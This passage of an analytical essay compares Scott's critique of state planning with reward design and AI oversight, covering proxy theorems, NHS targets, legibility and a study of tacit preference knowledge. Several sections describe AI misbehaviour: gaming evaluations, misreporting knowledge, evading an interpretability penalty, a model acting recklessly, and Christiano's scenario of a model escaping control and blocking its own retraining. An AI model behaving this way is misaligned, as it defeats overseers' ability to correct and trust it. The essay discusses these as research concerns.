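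The four kinds of failure need different responses. A coach can correct for ordinary error with statistics, and a developer can run an experiment to find out whether length causes quality. Neither method would help much against someone like Shipman, who could adapt to any check he knew about.

### Paying for one task and losing another

The eye hospital's managers had a limited number of appointments and moved them to the patients the target covered, without needing to falsify anything. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that explains why people neglect work that a target leaves out.

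In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She spends half of them preparing pupils for exams and half teaching them to argue and write, and finds both equally tiring. The school then offers a bonus of £5 for each extra hour of exam preparation. Every hour she moves from writing to exams now earns her £5 and takes no extra effort, so she will move hours unless she cares enough about writing to give up the money.

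To keep a teacher working on both exam preparation and writing, a school would have to make an hour spent on each equally rewarding. If the school can't measure students' writing, it can't pay her for improving it, so it can only restore the balance by reducing the exam bonus. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best bonus may be zero, even when the school can measure exam results perfectly, because strong pay for a measured task draws effort from unmeasured ones.

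This result holds only if the tasks compete for the same time or attention and the worker is willing to do some useful work without a bonus. A flat salary would be a poor choice for somebody who would do nothing without one. An employer can also redesign the jobs, giving the measurable tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another on a flat salary.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

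According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), choosing a reward for an AI system is closely related to the economists' problem of designing incentives for someone whose actions an employer can't fully observe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal is bound to end badly. They assume the following:

1. A person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each.
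2. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another.
3. A machine pursues a proxy that counts some of these features and leaves out at least one.
4. The machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.

If the machine settles on a final state, every feature the measure omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could still reduce an omitted feature a little to increase a counted one, so it would not have settled.

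That might be harmless if the omitted features hardly mattered. The main theorem therefore also assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, the machine will push the person's wellbeing below any given level, however low, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This is true of every proxy that leaves something out, whatever method the machine uses to pursue it.

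For example, suppose a forester divides ten units of resources between timber, t, and soil, s. The true value of the forest is ln t + ln s, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of timber or soil is worth less than the one before, and running out of either is ruinous. The proxy counts only timber.

| Timber (the proxy) | Soil | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
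| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

Moving a little from soil to timber changes the true value at a rate of 1/t − 1/s, which is positive as long as there is less timber than soil. Up to five units of timber, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a forester who checked both would find that more timber had always meant a better forest. Beyond five units, the true value falls, slowly at first. Going from 9 to 9.9 units raises the proxy by 10% but destroys more value than going from 5 to 9 did. As the soil approaches zero, the true value falls without limit.

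Early gains therefore do not show that a proxy is safe. In a forest, they may show only that it began with less timber than its soil could support. The first crop of German spruce was excellent, but the method used to grow it damaged the second.

#### What escapes the theorem

The result depends on how far the omitted features can fall. If a law kept at least two units of soil in the forest, the machine could never make the forest worse than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that balances advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of its community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and the true value is the sum of the amounts. The best mix gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. A machine that counts only revenue and engagement will raise both to about 7.1 and cut the others to zero, for a total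 of 14.1. The loss is substantial but limited, because cutting a feature below zero would not free any more resources.

Another solution is to forbid the machine to change anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this rule blocks good trades, since a forester who had to keep all eight units of soil could never reach the best mix. It is also hard to apply when nobody has a list of what the proxy omits.

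Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more hopeful about changing the proxy as the machine works. At the start of the forest example, a little more timber is worth four times as much as the same amount of soil, so it makes sense to count only timber. At five units of each, the two are worth the same, and the forester should stop the machine. A person can count the features they currently care about most, let the machine run briefly, look at the result and choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. A machine that might ruin the soil for a trivial gain in timber would have to be kept off from the start.

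The proof also assumes that the person can see the state of every feature, including those outside the proxy, and knows how much each one matters. A forester who didn't know that dead wood feeds the soil would not have known when to stop. So the remedy for gaming and neglect depends partly on knowledge that planners often lack.

The theorem doesn't cover a proxy that omits nothing, but such a proxy can still fail if it gives slightly too much credit to a means of reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that gets a large reward, M, for reaching a goal, but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere before it can try again. Suppose each round trip takes 100 steps, so that reaching the goal repeatedly gives an average reward of about M/100 per step. If the proxy also gives M/20 per step for waiting at a useful stage along the way, the machine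 gets more reward by waiting there forever and never reaching the goal, even though the designer wanted to encourage progress towards it.

### When targets work anyway

Bevan, who helped document the gaming, answered "No" in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009). He was not a neutral judge, because he had spent three years on secondment to a health inspectorate that published some of the ratings. But the comparison with the rest of Britain supports him on waiting times.

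That target had several advantages. Long waits had been a problem for 40 years, so shifting effort towards reducing them could do more good than if waits had already been short. Patients care about waiting, and a shorter wait usually benefits them in itself, whereas nobody benefits from having fewer windows in their house. Patients could also report how long they had waited, so researchers had a figure that didn't come from managers.

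Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care for adults. A three-star hospital could contain a very bad department. A target for waiting times can therefore succeed even though the star ratings remain a poor guide to which hospital is safest.

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, since the alternatives had their own long record of problems. They proposed independent checks of the reported data and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when. Drivers, for example, may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on or what speed will trigger it. They also wanted inspectors to visit hospitals at random and talk to people. In the 1990s, many children died after heart surgery at a Bristol hospital, and staff there were distressed. The star ratings would not have registered those deaths,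 but Bevan and Hood thought a visitor might have heard about them.

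## Does the comparison between planners and AI overseers hold?

Legal and economic theories already include a role for the AI developer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats the designer of an AI system as a principal, someone who gives a task to an agent, and attributes the trouble to the gap between what the designer wants and what the designer rewards. On that view, the developer is much like a Soviet ministry and the AI system is like a factory. But Scott's planners ruled over people, and people have several roles in AI oversight.

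| | Who plans | What they govern | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet grain collection | The ministry | Farms and the people on them | Grain delivered |
| Training a model | The developer | The model | Reward |
| Testing before release | The developer and outside evaluators | The model | Test scores |
| AI law | Legislators and regulators | Developers and institutions that use models | Computing power, test scores, intended use |
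| Lending by algorithm | The bank | Borrowers | Predicted risk of default |

In training and testing, people are trying to control the AI system, whereas in lending it is the planner's tool. Writers who apply Scott to AI often fail to distinguish these roles, though a bank can treat thousands of borrowers badly with a model that does exactly what the bank wanted. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the converse point that even if everyone agrees on how to decide what a system should do, the proxies may still be wrong and the overseers may still lack information.

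### Who knows what the overseers don't?

Users have local knowledge of their own situation. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a diet may have a kidney disease that makes a normally healthy diet dangerous. They can usually tell the chatbot about it. Users can also complain or switch to another product, which Soviet peasants could not do.

Nurses, lawyers and programmers judge good work in their trade partly through knowledge they can't put into a rubric. AI developers pay them to write and score answers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals find it worthwhile to turn their tacit knowledge into training data for their replacements. Those who realize how the data will be used may withhold information, as the Tuscans did in 1427.

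Researchers who work with one model every day learn its habits, such as which kinds of question it gives confident but unreliable answers to. They are the closest match to Scott's harbour pilot. But developers release new models every few months, so much of this knowledge goes out of date before anyone has had the long practice that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs.

A model may also know things that its overseers don't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for "informed oversight", in which the overseer has access to everything the system knows. That includes things the system can't explain, just as people can be unaware of the biases behind their decisions. Chinese village leaders also knew more than the government, and they reported whatever figure suited them. A model may likewise misreport what it knows if training penalises honest answers, though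 developers can at least try to look inside it. Even complete access to a model's knowledge wouldn't reveal harms the model doesn't know about, such as those of a drug it recommends.

### High-tech modernism

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade coined the term "high-tech modernism" in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) to describe the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life. They argue that it comes from the same wish for control as high modernism but discards less information. A nineteenth-century office sorted people into a few broad categories, while Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves them as their choices change.

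It is also harder to see. American lenders used to mark whole neighbourhoods, mostly Black ones, as bad risks, and anyone could see this on a map. Credit scoring replaced the map with a number for each person, and machine learning added weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Applicants penalised for low batteries can't find others with the same grievance as easily as families in a marked neighbourhood could, even if they learn that battery level counted against them.

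Here AI looks worse than Scott's schemes. Farrell and Fourcade point out that under high modernism, the public noticed the failures and officials ignored them. If people don't know how an institution has classified them, they can't complain about it. Still, the examples concern lenders, streaming services and social media, so they bear mainly on AI as a tool for governing people. *High-Tech Modernism*, a reply by Janeway (2023), noted that the idea seems designed for advanced, "quasi-liberal" economies, which makes it less useful for understanding the authoritarian states that worried Scott most.

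Farrell returned to the subject after Scott's death in 2024. In *High Modernism made our world*, he wrote that a language model is neither a set of hard-and-fast rules nor metis. He left open whether such models would ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier's essay *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) raises another problem, which applies to both training and lending. In Scott's cases, officials both drew up the tables and read them. Now software can turn raw data into a picture of the world, and other software can act on that picture. The result may be legible to a machine but "not to the person who actually is in charge".

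People adapt to these systems too. Raghavan and Schneier mention Amazon drivers who hang smartphones in trees to trick the system, and restaurants that call themselves "Thai Food Near Me". In *The slovenly wilderness*, Rob Horning predicted from his reading of Scott that people would develop new local knowledge to make AI systems seem to work. The drivers' trick is a kind of local knowledge, though it helps the drivers and not the system. But Raghavan and Schneier go too far when they write that large-scale abstractions inevitably fail, since the smallpox campaign succeeded using case counts from dozens of countries.

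### A quarrel about alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Weyl, an economist, explicitly applied Scott's book to alignment in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019). He argued that a small group of specialists will never state everything that matters for the public good in its own formal language. If alignment means specifying the good and handing that specification to a powerful system, the problem is, in his words, "inherently insoluble on the terms in which it has been posed".

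He compared it to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public, when most people would rather not have a dictator. He wanted institutions that stop any AI system or small group from gaining so much power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Scott, using his account of metis to explain why spreading decisions among many bodies can succeed where a single planning centre can't.

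Weyl's argument is somewhat weaker now, because developers don't have to define the good before they train a model. They can train it on people's choices between answers, and those choices may reflect things the people couldn't have stated, although somebody still picks the people and the questions.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community*, objected that alignment researchers already want systems that people can understand. It also argued that a hostile AI system far more capable than people would not need to obey human laws. That seems right, but laws could still restrain a company before it built one.

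The post then argues that legibility would be unnecessary if researchers solved alignment, because "we know exactly what the system's goals are: The goals we gave it". This is nearly a pure case of overconfidence in calculability, because researchers would still need some way to find out that they had succeeded, and reading the system's goals is the obvious way. The post is more convincing when it questions why plans that the public can read should be any safer, since voters may find a leader's charisma easier to read than the leader's competence.

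In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander rejected Weyl's use of the book. He complained that critics of planning always analyse the same few disasters, and offered mass vaccination and the desegregation of American schools as cases where experts overrode fierce local objections and were right. He also defended formal rules as a protection against bias. A simple rule for drawing electoral districts might slightly favour one party, but anyone can inspect it, and a committee that draws each boundary by hand can favour a party much more precisely. Setting a test in advance similarly makes it harder for AI developers to find reasons to trust their own product.

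Alexander did not argue with Weyl's section on AI because he thought it kinder to skip it. But he noticed that Weyl and James Scott use "legibility" in opposite senses. Scott meant that officials can understand the people they govern, while Weyl meant that the people can understand the officials' plans. An AI model may be illegible in both senses, to the developers who govern it and to the public it affects.

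### Copies and pressure

Developers can repeat a test, which gives them a great advantage over a ministry. They can save a model's weights, its adjustable numbers, and run it again with one word of the request changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 2,000 runs of some task. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 10,000 runs is 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so that many runs will almost certainly reveal it.

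But developers copy the model and not the world around it, as if a Tanzanian planner could have copied the farmers but not their soil. Ten million runs won't reveal misbehaviour that occurs only in a situation the test leaves out. Repetition also helps less if the model can recognise a test. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which explains why he went back to lead the Alignment Research Center, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI system that simply wanted people to use it as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look good in every evaluation.

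Training puts more pressure on a measure than Soviet managers did, which supports the critics of calculation. A Soviet manager who inflated his reports had to think of the trick, find accomplices and risk prison. Training may score millions of answers, and it reinforces any behaviour that raised the reward, including tricks nobody had thought of.

Alexander gives an example in *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Researchers can record a model's internal activity while it processes many texts about cats, then average the recordings to get a pattern that usually indicates cats. Suppose they penalise the model during training whenever this pattern appears, while still rewarding it for predicting text about cats. Training can satisfy both demands by representing cats with a different pattern, so the penalty disappears but the model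 uses the concept as much as before. No one involved had a motive to cheat, and switching patterns sacrificed almost nothing, whereas a French homeowner who wanted to lower his window tax had to pay for bricks.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

After the famine, China's government was still able to cut its grain quotas, but some researchers fear that an AI failure could leave nobody able to correct it.

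*Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026), a LessWrong post, gives three reasons to fear a superintelligent model, one far more capable than people. It could kill or impoverish billions of people quickly, it could be very different from earlier models, and nobody could easily alter it after its release. The post argues that these dangers are worse together than the sum of each alone. That is plausible, because a fast disaster is less of a threat if an earlier model showed signs of the danger, and so is an unfamiliar model if its developer can withdraw it.

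Christiano describes how people might lose control of AI for good. Developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, which may teach a model to avoid penalties rather than bad behaviour. If such a model escaped control, its developers would try to find out, regain control and retrain it. The model would therefore have a reason to prevent each of these steps, and Christiano thinks a very powerful, widely used system could probably do so permanently. He doesn't expect this of existing systems. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that current methods of alignment and control break down before AI broadly surpasses people.

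Whether the comparison holds depends partly on whether small failures give warning of large ones. Christiano sees no surprising step, other than greater ability, between a model that tries to hack a website to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government. If he is right, people can learn about the danger from today's failures, though he doubts that these will show them how to remove it. If new models differ greatly from old ones, which is the concern in the LessWrong post, today's failures may not even give warning. Both arguments are forecasts, and no past case can settle them in the way that the second crop of spruce settled the question about the soil.

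Irreversibility makes overconfidence more dangerous, but it also weakens Scott's remedy. He advised planners to take small steps and prefer those they could reverse. That works when mistakes show up while they are still small. When they might not, people have to rely more on calculation in advance, with all its faults.

AI overseers also can't turn to anyone with experience. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the usual checks on power assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can leave decisions to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost imagined a superintelligent authority with limited powers, assessed it on six dimensions, including accountability and whether people could correct it, and found structural failures in four. Checks that normally work independently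 also began to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to follow what the authority does.

The example is hypothetical, and people do oversee experts who know more than they do. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can ask how many of a surgeon's patients survived. But this check works only if the patient can recognise a good result and there are enough earlier patients to count. Critics of planning tell planners to listen to people with long experience, such as a farmer who has had twenty harvests. That advice is also hard to apply to AI oversight, because nobody has experience with a system far more capable than people.

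### Too little legibility

Scott's states made people legible in order to tax, conscript and move them. AI developers have nearly the opposite problem, since they can't understand what they have built. Christiano can give GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, a set of simple maths problems and count how many it solves. But nobody can predict that number by studying how the model works, so nobody knows which change in the questions would make it start failing. He believes this incomprehensibility is at the root of the alignment problem. His centre is looking for explanations of how models work, and he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

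Researchers have plenty of data but struggle to interpret it. *The Story So Far* explains that they can see every artificial neuron in a model and every connection between them. They first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but found nothing like that. In 2023 they had some success in matching concepts to combinations of neurons, but many of the matches later turned out to be vague. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

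Acting on a partial understanding can make things worse. When Anthropic's Mythos model took reckless actions on the computer it was running on, researchers found patterns of activity inside it that seemed to represent security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these patterns made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had marked actions as risky and to be avoided. German foresters made much the same mistake when they cleared away dead wood. Anthropic's researchers discovered their mistake quickly because they could run the model again.

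Newer methods train a second AI model to translate the first one's internal activity into English. The translations can be useful, but the second model can't explain how it produced them, and it tends to guess when its confidence is low. The overseer is then reading one machine's account of another, the situation Raghavan and Schneier described. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* extends this concern to science, where AI systems may produce results in concepts that people can't follow.

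Language models might also reduce the loss of context that has long come with legibility. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes using them to show institutions the kinds of context that standard metrics leave out. A hospital could use a model to summarize what ten thousand patients wrote about their care, instead of looking only at their average rating. Its managers couldn't check the whole summary, but they could read a few hundred of the comments to see whether it was fair.

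Making a model more legible seems safer than making a village more legible, because it doesn't expose anyone to taxation. The risk comes from how developers use the readings of the model's internal workings. If they train the model until the readings look good, they may only get a model that produces good readings, just as training against the cat pattern produces a model without that pattern.

### What survives of the comparison

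German forestry is the closest of Scott's cases to training a model. Trees could not refuse or complain, and the foresters did their damage by rebuilding the forest to suit their tables. Training similarly rebuilds a model to suit a score, so the most harmful part of the foresters' method is the normal way of making an AI system. Developers can find out what the score missed without waiting eighty years, provided they check something other than the score.

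The comparison with Soviet collectivisation is much weaker. Developers can't force most people to use a chatbot, and customers, journalists and outside researchers are free to object, at least in democracies. So the two conditions for disaster that concern power are mostly missing for now. If Christiano's fears came true, unchecked power would return, but the AI system would hold it instead of the planners.

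Some people already have little chance to refuse algorithmic decisions. A person whose benefits office relies on an algorithm's score can't take the claim to a competitor, so they are more like a resettled Tanzanian farmer than someone choosing a chatbot. Unlike the farmer, who knew what the government had done, the claimant may not know how the decision was made.

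## Can machine learning absorb knowledge that people cannot state?

Critics of planning assumed that a central office could use only what people stated and sent to it. Machine learning lets the office use records of what people did. For example, a developer can train a model on photographs that thousands of people have sorted into cats and dogs, even though few of those people could explain exactly how they tell the two apart.

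Programmers used to write out every step a computer took, so they could automate a task only if somebody could explain it. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox", after Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Autor thought it was why computers had taken over much of the work of bookkeepers and clerks, who follow set procedures, but little of the work of managers or cleaners, who rely on judgement and common sense. Machine learning removes the need for an explanation when a developer can supply enough examples of the task done well.

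Driving is a good example. *AI won’t fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay defending markets, cites Polanyi's view that studying the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. He may have been right about the theory, but engineers have since built cars that drive themselves well.

### When it pays to centralise

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argued that AI weakens two of the reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. It turns what a local manager knows into data and model weights, which a head office can copy and own. It also lets the head office take in far more information at once.

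Their model has a head office and two managers, who might each run a café. A manager can make an effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. She will try harder if she keeps more of what the effort earns, which depends on who owns the cafés.

In the model, her share is the average of what she adds across every possible order in which the three parties could join the business. In half the orders she joins before the head office, so she adds only what she could achieve alone. In a sixth she joins when only the head office is there. In the remaining third she joins last, and what she adds is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

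Suppose an hour of her effort is worth £6 when the head office works with her café alone, and she could achieve a fifth of that, £1.20, by herself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this fraction α, which is 0.2 here. If she owns her café, she gets a sixth of £6 plus half of £1.20, or £1.60. If the head office owns both cafés, she could achieve nothing without it, but coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of her hour by λ. She then gets a sixth of £6 × λ, or £1 × λ. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive than owning her café if λ is more than 1.6.

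Centralising is certainly worthwhile when λ > 1 + 3α. It may also be worthwhile when λ is lower, because the head office has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

The result changes if the managers can't transfer their local knowledge. The second café is no use to the head office without the second manager, because nobody else knows how to run it. The first manager would get £1 under central ownership and £1.60 as an owner, and the head office's incentive would be the same either way. It is therefore better for the managers to own the cafés, however large the gains from coordination might have been. This is Hayek's conclusion, but it depends on local knowledge being impossible to transfer, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI removes that condition.

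A head office also needs the capacity to process what it learns. If it can handle K of N cafés, and the managers are alike, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, coordination must make a manager's effort about 12 times as valuable if the head office can handle only ten cafés, but just over 20 per cent more valuable if it can handle all 100.

The algebra shows what follows if a head office can acquire local knowledge, but not whether it can. Much of the evidence on that question comes from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters can now learn from its tills that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which once only the shopkeeper would have known. The knowledge in these examples was local but not tacit.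 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to AI systems that learn from transcripts of skilled people at work, which is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

### Objections from economists

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb suggested that the knowledge might move in the opposite direction. A franchise's head office often has the skills that are hard to explain, in marketing and supply, while the local shops follow a manual. With a good AI system, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand and plan stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but expect centralisation to prevail when the local businesses depend heavily on one another.

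Goldfarb also doubted that a model of one firm could support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. That doubt seems justified, because the head office and the managers in the model agree on who will own what and then share the proceeds, while Soviet peasants made no such agreement.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that concentrated power would be a serious danger even if a central authority could do all the necessary calculations. He said that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine and used it to extract as much grain as possible. His account may understate the role of error, since Meng and colleagues suspect that inflexible quotas contributed to that famine as they did to China's. But Acemoglu was right that better information does not make a ruler more willing to leave people enough to eat. He also thought the AI industry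 was centralising information, and that regulation might be needed to keep information dispersed.

The AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in arguing that planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and privately held, "not because of insufficient intelligence". Boudreaux (DBx, 2026), who quoted a newspaper report of this argument, added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could. Neither statement is evidence about how much tacit knowledge a model can learn, but researchers have begun to measure something close to it.

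### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compares three ways of predicting which texts people would prefer. It uses judgements that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which changes programmers merged into their code and which jokes readers voted up. The dataset contains 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, in 42 tasks across seven fields. Most of the judgements come from totals of votes and similar reactions, and only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions.

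The simplest predictor used only programs, which might check whether a code change made failing tests pass. Another also used written criteria, such as whether a story could be read aloud without stumbling, and a language model scored each text against them. The researchers also trained a model directly on the texts and people's judgements, so that it could pick up patterns nobody had described.

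Each predictor's score is how often it ranked a preferred text above one that people had passed over. Guessing would score 50 per cent. For votes on short stories, programs scored 60.9 per cent, programs and criteria together 66.5 per cent, and the trained model 79.2 per cent. Programs and criteria together therefore gained 16.5 points over guessing, which is 57 per cent of the trained model's 29.2-point gain and leaves a gap of 43 per cent.

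Only 28 of the 42 tasks had all the results needed to calculate this gap. The averages below cover 19 of them.

| Field | Average gap | Largest gap in one task |
|---|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 39% | 42% |
| Creative writing | 39% | 43% |
| Humour | 15% | 19% |
| Programming | 14% | 28% |
| Comments on proposed regulations | 14% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 12% | 26% |
| Press releases | 11% | 11% |

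Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85 per cent of what the trained model could predict about votes on jokes. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. But one of the best criteria was whether a joke was likely to spread, and a person could hardly judge that without already having a feel for jokes. The language model that scored the criteria may also have supplied some tacit knowledge of its own. If so, the gap between the criteria and the trained model understates how much the written criteria leave out.

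#### Did the researchers miss some criteria?

The gap could mean that nobody had thought of the right criteria. The researchers searched for more in several rounds, drawing partly on over 53,000 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. For story votes, increasing the criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 60.7 to 66.5 per cent, and the trend pointed to a limit of 66.8 per cent.

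They also adapted a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the last round of searching added G to the score, and a fraction μ of the criteria it proposed were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about G × μ/(1 − μ). For example, if the last round added one point and a fifth of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about a quarter of a point. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first.

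The undiscovered criteria could still account for more than 5 points of the gap of about 16 in predicting how often other researchers would cite a paper. No specialist wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might have written better ones than the search found.

In one case the missing knowledge was local and quite easy to state. A single model based on written criteria scored only 60.6 per cent at predicting which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums. When the researchers fitted the criteria separately to each forum, the score for the forum on books reached 83.7 per cent. The moderators' standards could be put into words, but the forums weighted them differently. In eight other tasks, fitting the criteria separately to each subfield did not close the gap.

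#### Did the trained model learn the wrong thing?

A trained model can also predict votes from cues that have little to do with quality, such as when a story was posted. The researchers looked for such cues and controlled for them. For story votes, controlling for 70 cues lowered the trained model's score from 79 to about 74 per cent, still well above the score for the criteria.

The evidence for a gap is much stronger for stories and citations than for most of the other tasks. In the strictest version of this check, which covered 13 tasks, the trained model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three: story votes, citations and one task on comments about regulations, where its lead was within the noise. The check is severe, because it removes everything associated with a cue such as length, even if longer stories really are better.

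Even for citations, some of the trained model's advantage came from information about what else researchers had published. When Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria-based model data on how well similar papers had done, the gap between the two models shrank by 46 per cent. The same kind of data made no difference for jokes.

#### The number of judges

The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. It was largest for votes and citations, and smallest for prizes and editors' selections. One list of the year's best very short stories showed no gap. The correlation only loosely fits Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Votes involve more people than prizes do, so the correlation may just reflect the difference between voting and selecting.

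#### Which model agreed with people?

The researchers compared the two models' choices between a highly cited paper and a less cited one. The models disagreed on 15,417 of 56,901 pairs. The trained model was right on 12,565 of those, 4.4 times as many as the criteria-based model. The ratio was lower for papers that a conference accepted (2.1), stories (1.5) and answers to mathematics questions (1.4).

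They also looked for an effect like Goodhart's law. For each story prompt or question, they mixed texts written by language models with a few written by people, then took the text ranked highest by the trained model and the one ranked highest by the written criteria. The trained model's top text ranked at about the 70th percentile under the criteria, while the criteria's top text ranked at only about the 60th percentile under the trained model. A likely reason is that the trained model had learned most of what the criteria cover, as well as things they do not. Selecting by written criteria would therefore lose more unstated judgement than selecting by the trained model would lose stated judgement.

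This is suggestive, but it isn't yet evidence that training on criteria makes writing worse. The researchers left reinforcement learning, which changes a model to raise its reward, to later work. The asymmetry is only about five percentile points for stories and jokes, and it disappears for mathematics. Nobody rated the machine-written texts, so the researchers used the trained model's ranking as a proxy for human taste. It may not have been a good proxy, since in the larger story experiment, selecting by the criteria produced a human-written story 74 per cent of the time, while selecting by the trained model did so only 55 per cent of the time.

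Spangher and colleagues measured the difference between two predictors and ruled out several explanations for it, but they don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. Their result still poses a problem for both sides of the argument about planning. Defenders of written standards have to explain why hundreds of criteria missed so much of what readers agreed on. Critics can no longer conclude that knowledge nobody can state is unavailable to a central office, because the trained model, which was small by current standards, recovered some of that knowledge from text and a record of people's choices.

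### What the examples leave out

A model can't learn from examples that don't exist yet. In 1979 Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that more data on what people said they wanted would not have helped, because people came to want a Walkman partly by seeing one. An AI system might well have suggested the product, and it could run trials of its own, but somebody would still have had to sell a few to find out whether people would buy it.

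Centralising could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may have less reason to develop their skills if a central owner controls decisions. A café manager may stop trying to learn about her neighbourhood if she expects the head office to copy what she learns and then do without her.

Other knowledge leaves no record. The essay describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is hiding something. A bank could train a model on meeting transcripts and repayment records, but these would leave out the handshake and the pauses. Cameras could capture some of that, though borrowers might behave differently in front of them. Rare events are a harder problem, because even a complete record contains few examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this limit but expect it to shrink as models learn more from less data.

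Cosmos Institute goes further and argues that a system can never fully escape the choices of whoever decided what to record. That is true in a sense, but those choices don't fully determine what the system learns. Spangher and colleagues chose to record stories and votes, and their trained model still found patterns in the stories that nobody had chosen.

Groups also keep revising what they value. Spangher and colleagues give the example of a genuine love letter. No fixed rule can work for writing one, because a formula for sounding sincere would soon stop sounding sincere if everyone learned it. Developers can retrain a model on newer letters, but only after people have written them. Sometimes people need to work out a shared standard among themselves. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time when applying the same written code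 to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) distinguishes two kinds of practical knowledge. One is familiarity with a particular system, such as a company's computers, and automation can gradually absorb this kind. The other forms during an encounter and is lost when it is turned into a formula. For example, when an oncologist discusses treatment with a patient and a divided family, the patient may not know what "quality of life" means to them until the conversation is under way. A harbour's channels, by contrast, stay the same when a pilot learns them.

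Li is right that no one could collect this knowledge beforehand, but an AI system might also acquire it by talking with the patient and responding to what they say. Li's better argument is that society may want a named doctor to answer for the decision, even if a machine would have made the same one.

### A model's knowledge and its overseers' knowledge

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a head office acquires local knowledge by owning the system that contains it. But the head office's staff may understand no more than before. They can use the knowledge only by trusting the system's output.

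Spangher and colleagues tried to find out what their trained model had learned about stories. They isolated patterns in its internal activity that tracked the judgement missing from the criteria, and had a language model describe the twelve strongest. They scored every story against these descriptions. For eleven of the twelve, the scores had almost no relation to the original pattern. Two people who read texts where the gap was large noticed clear writing, surprising turns and novelty, but these observations also closed hardly any of it.

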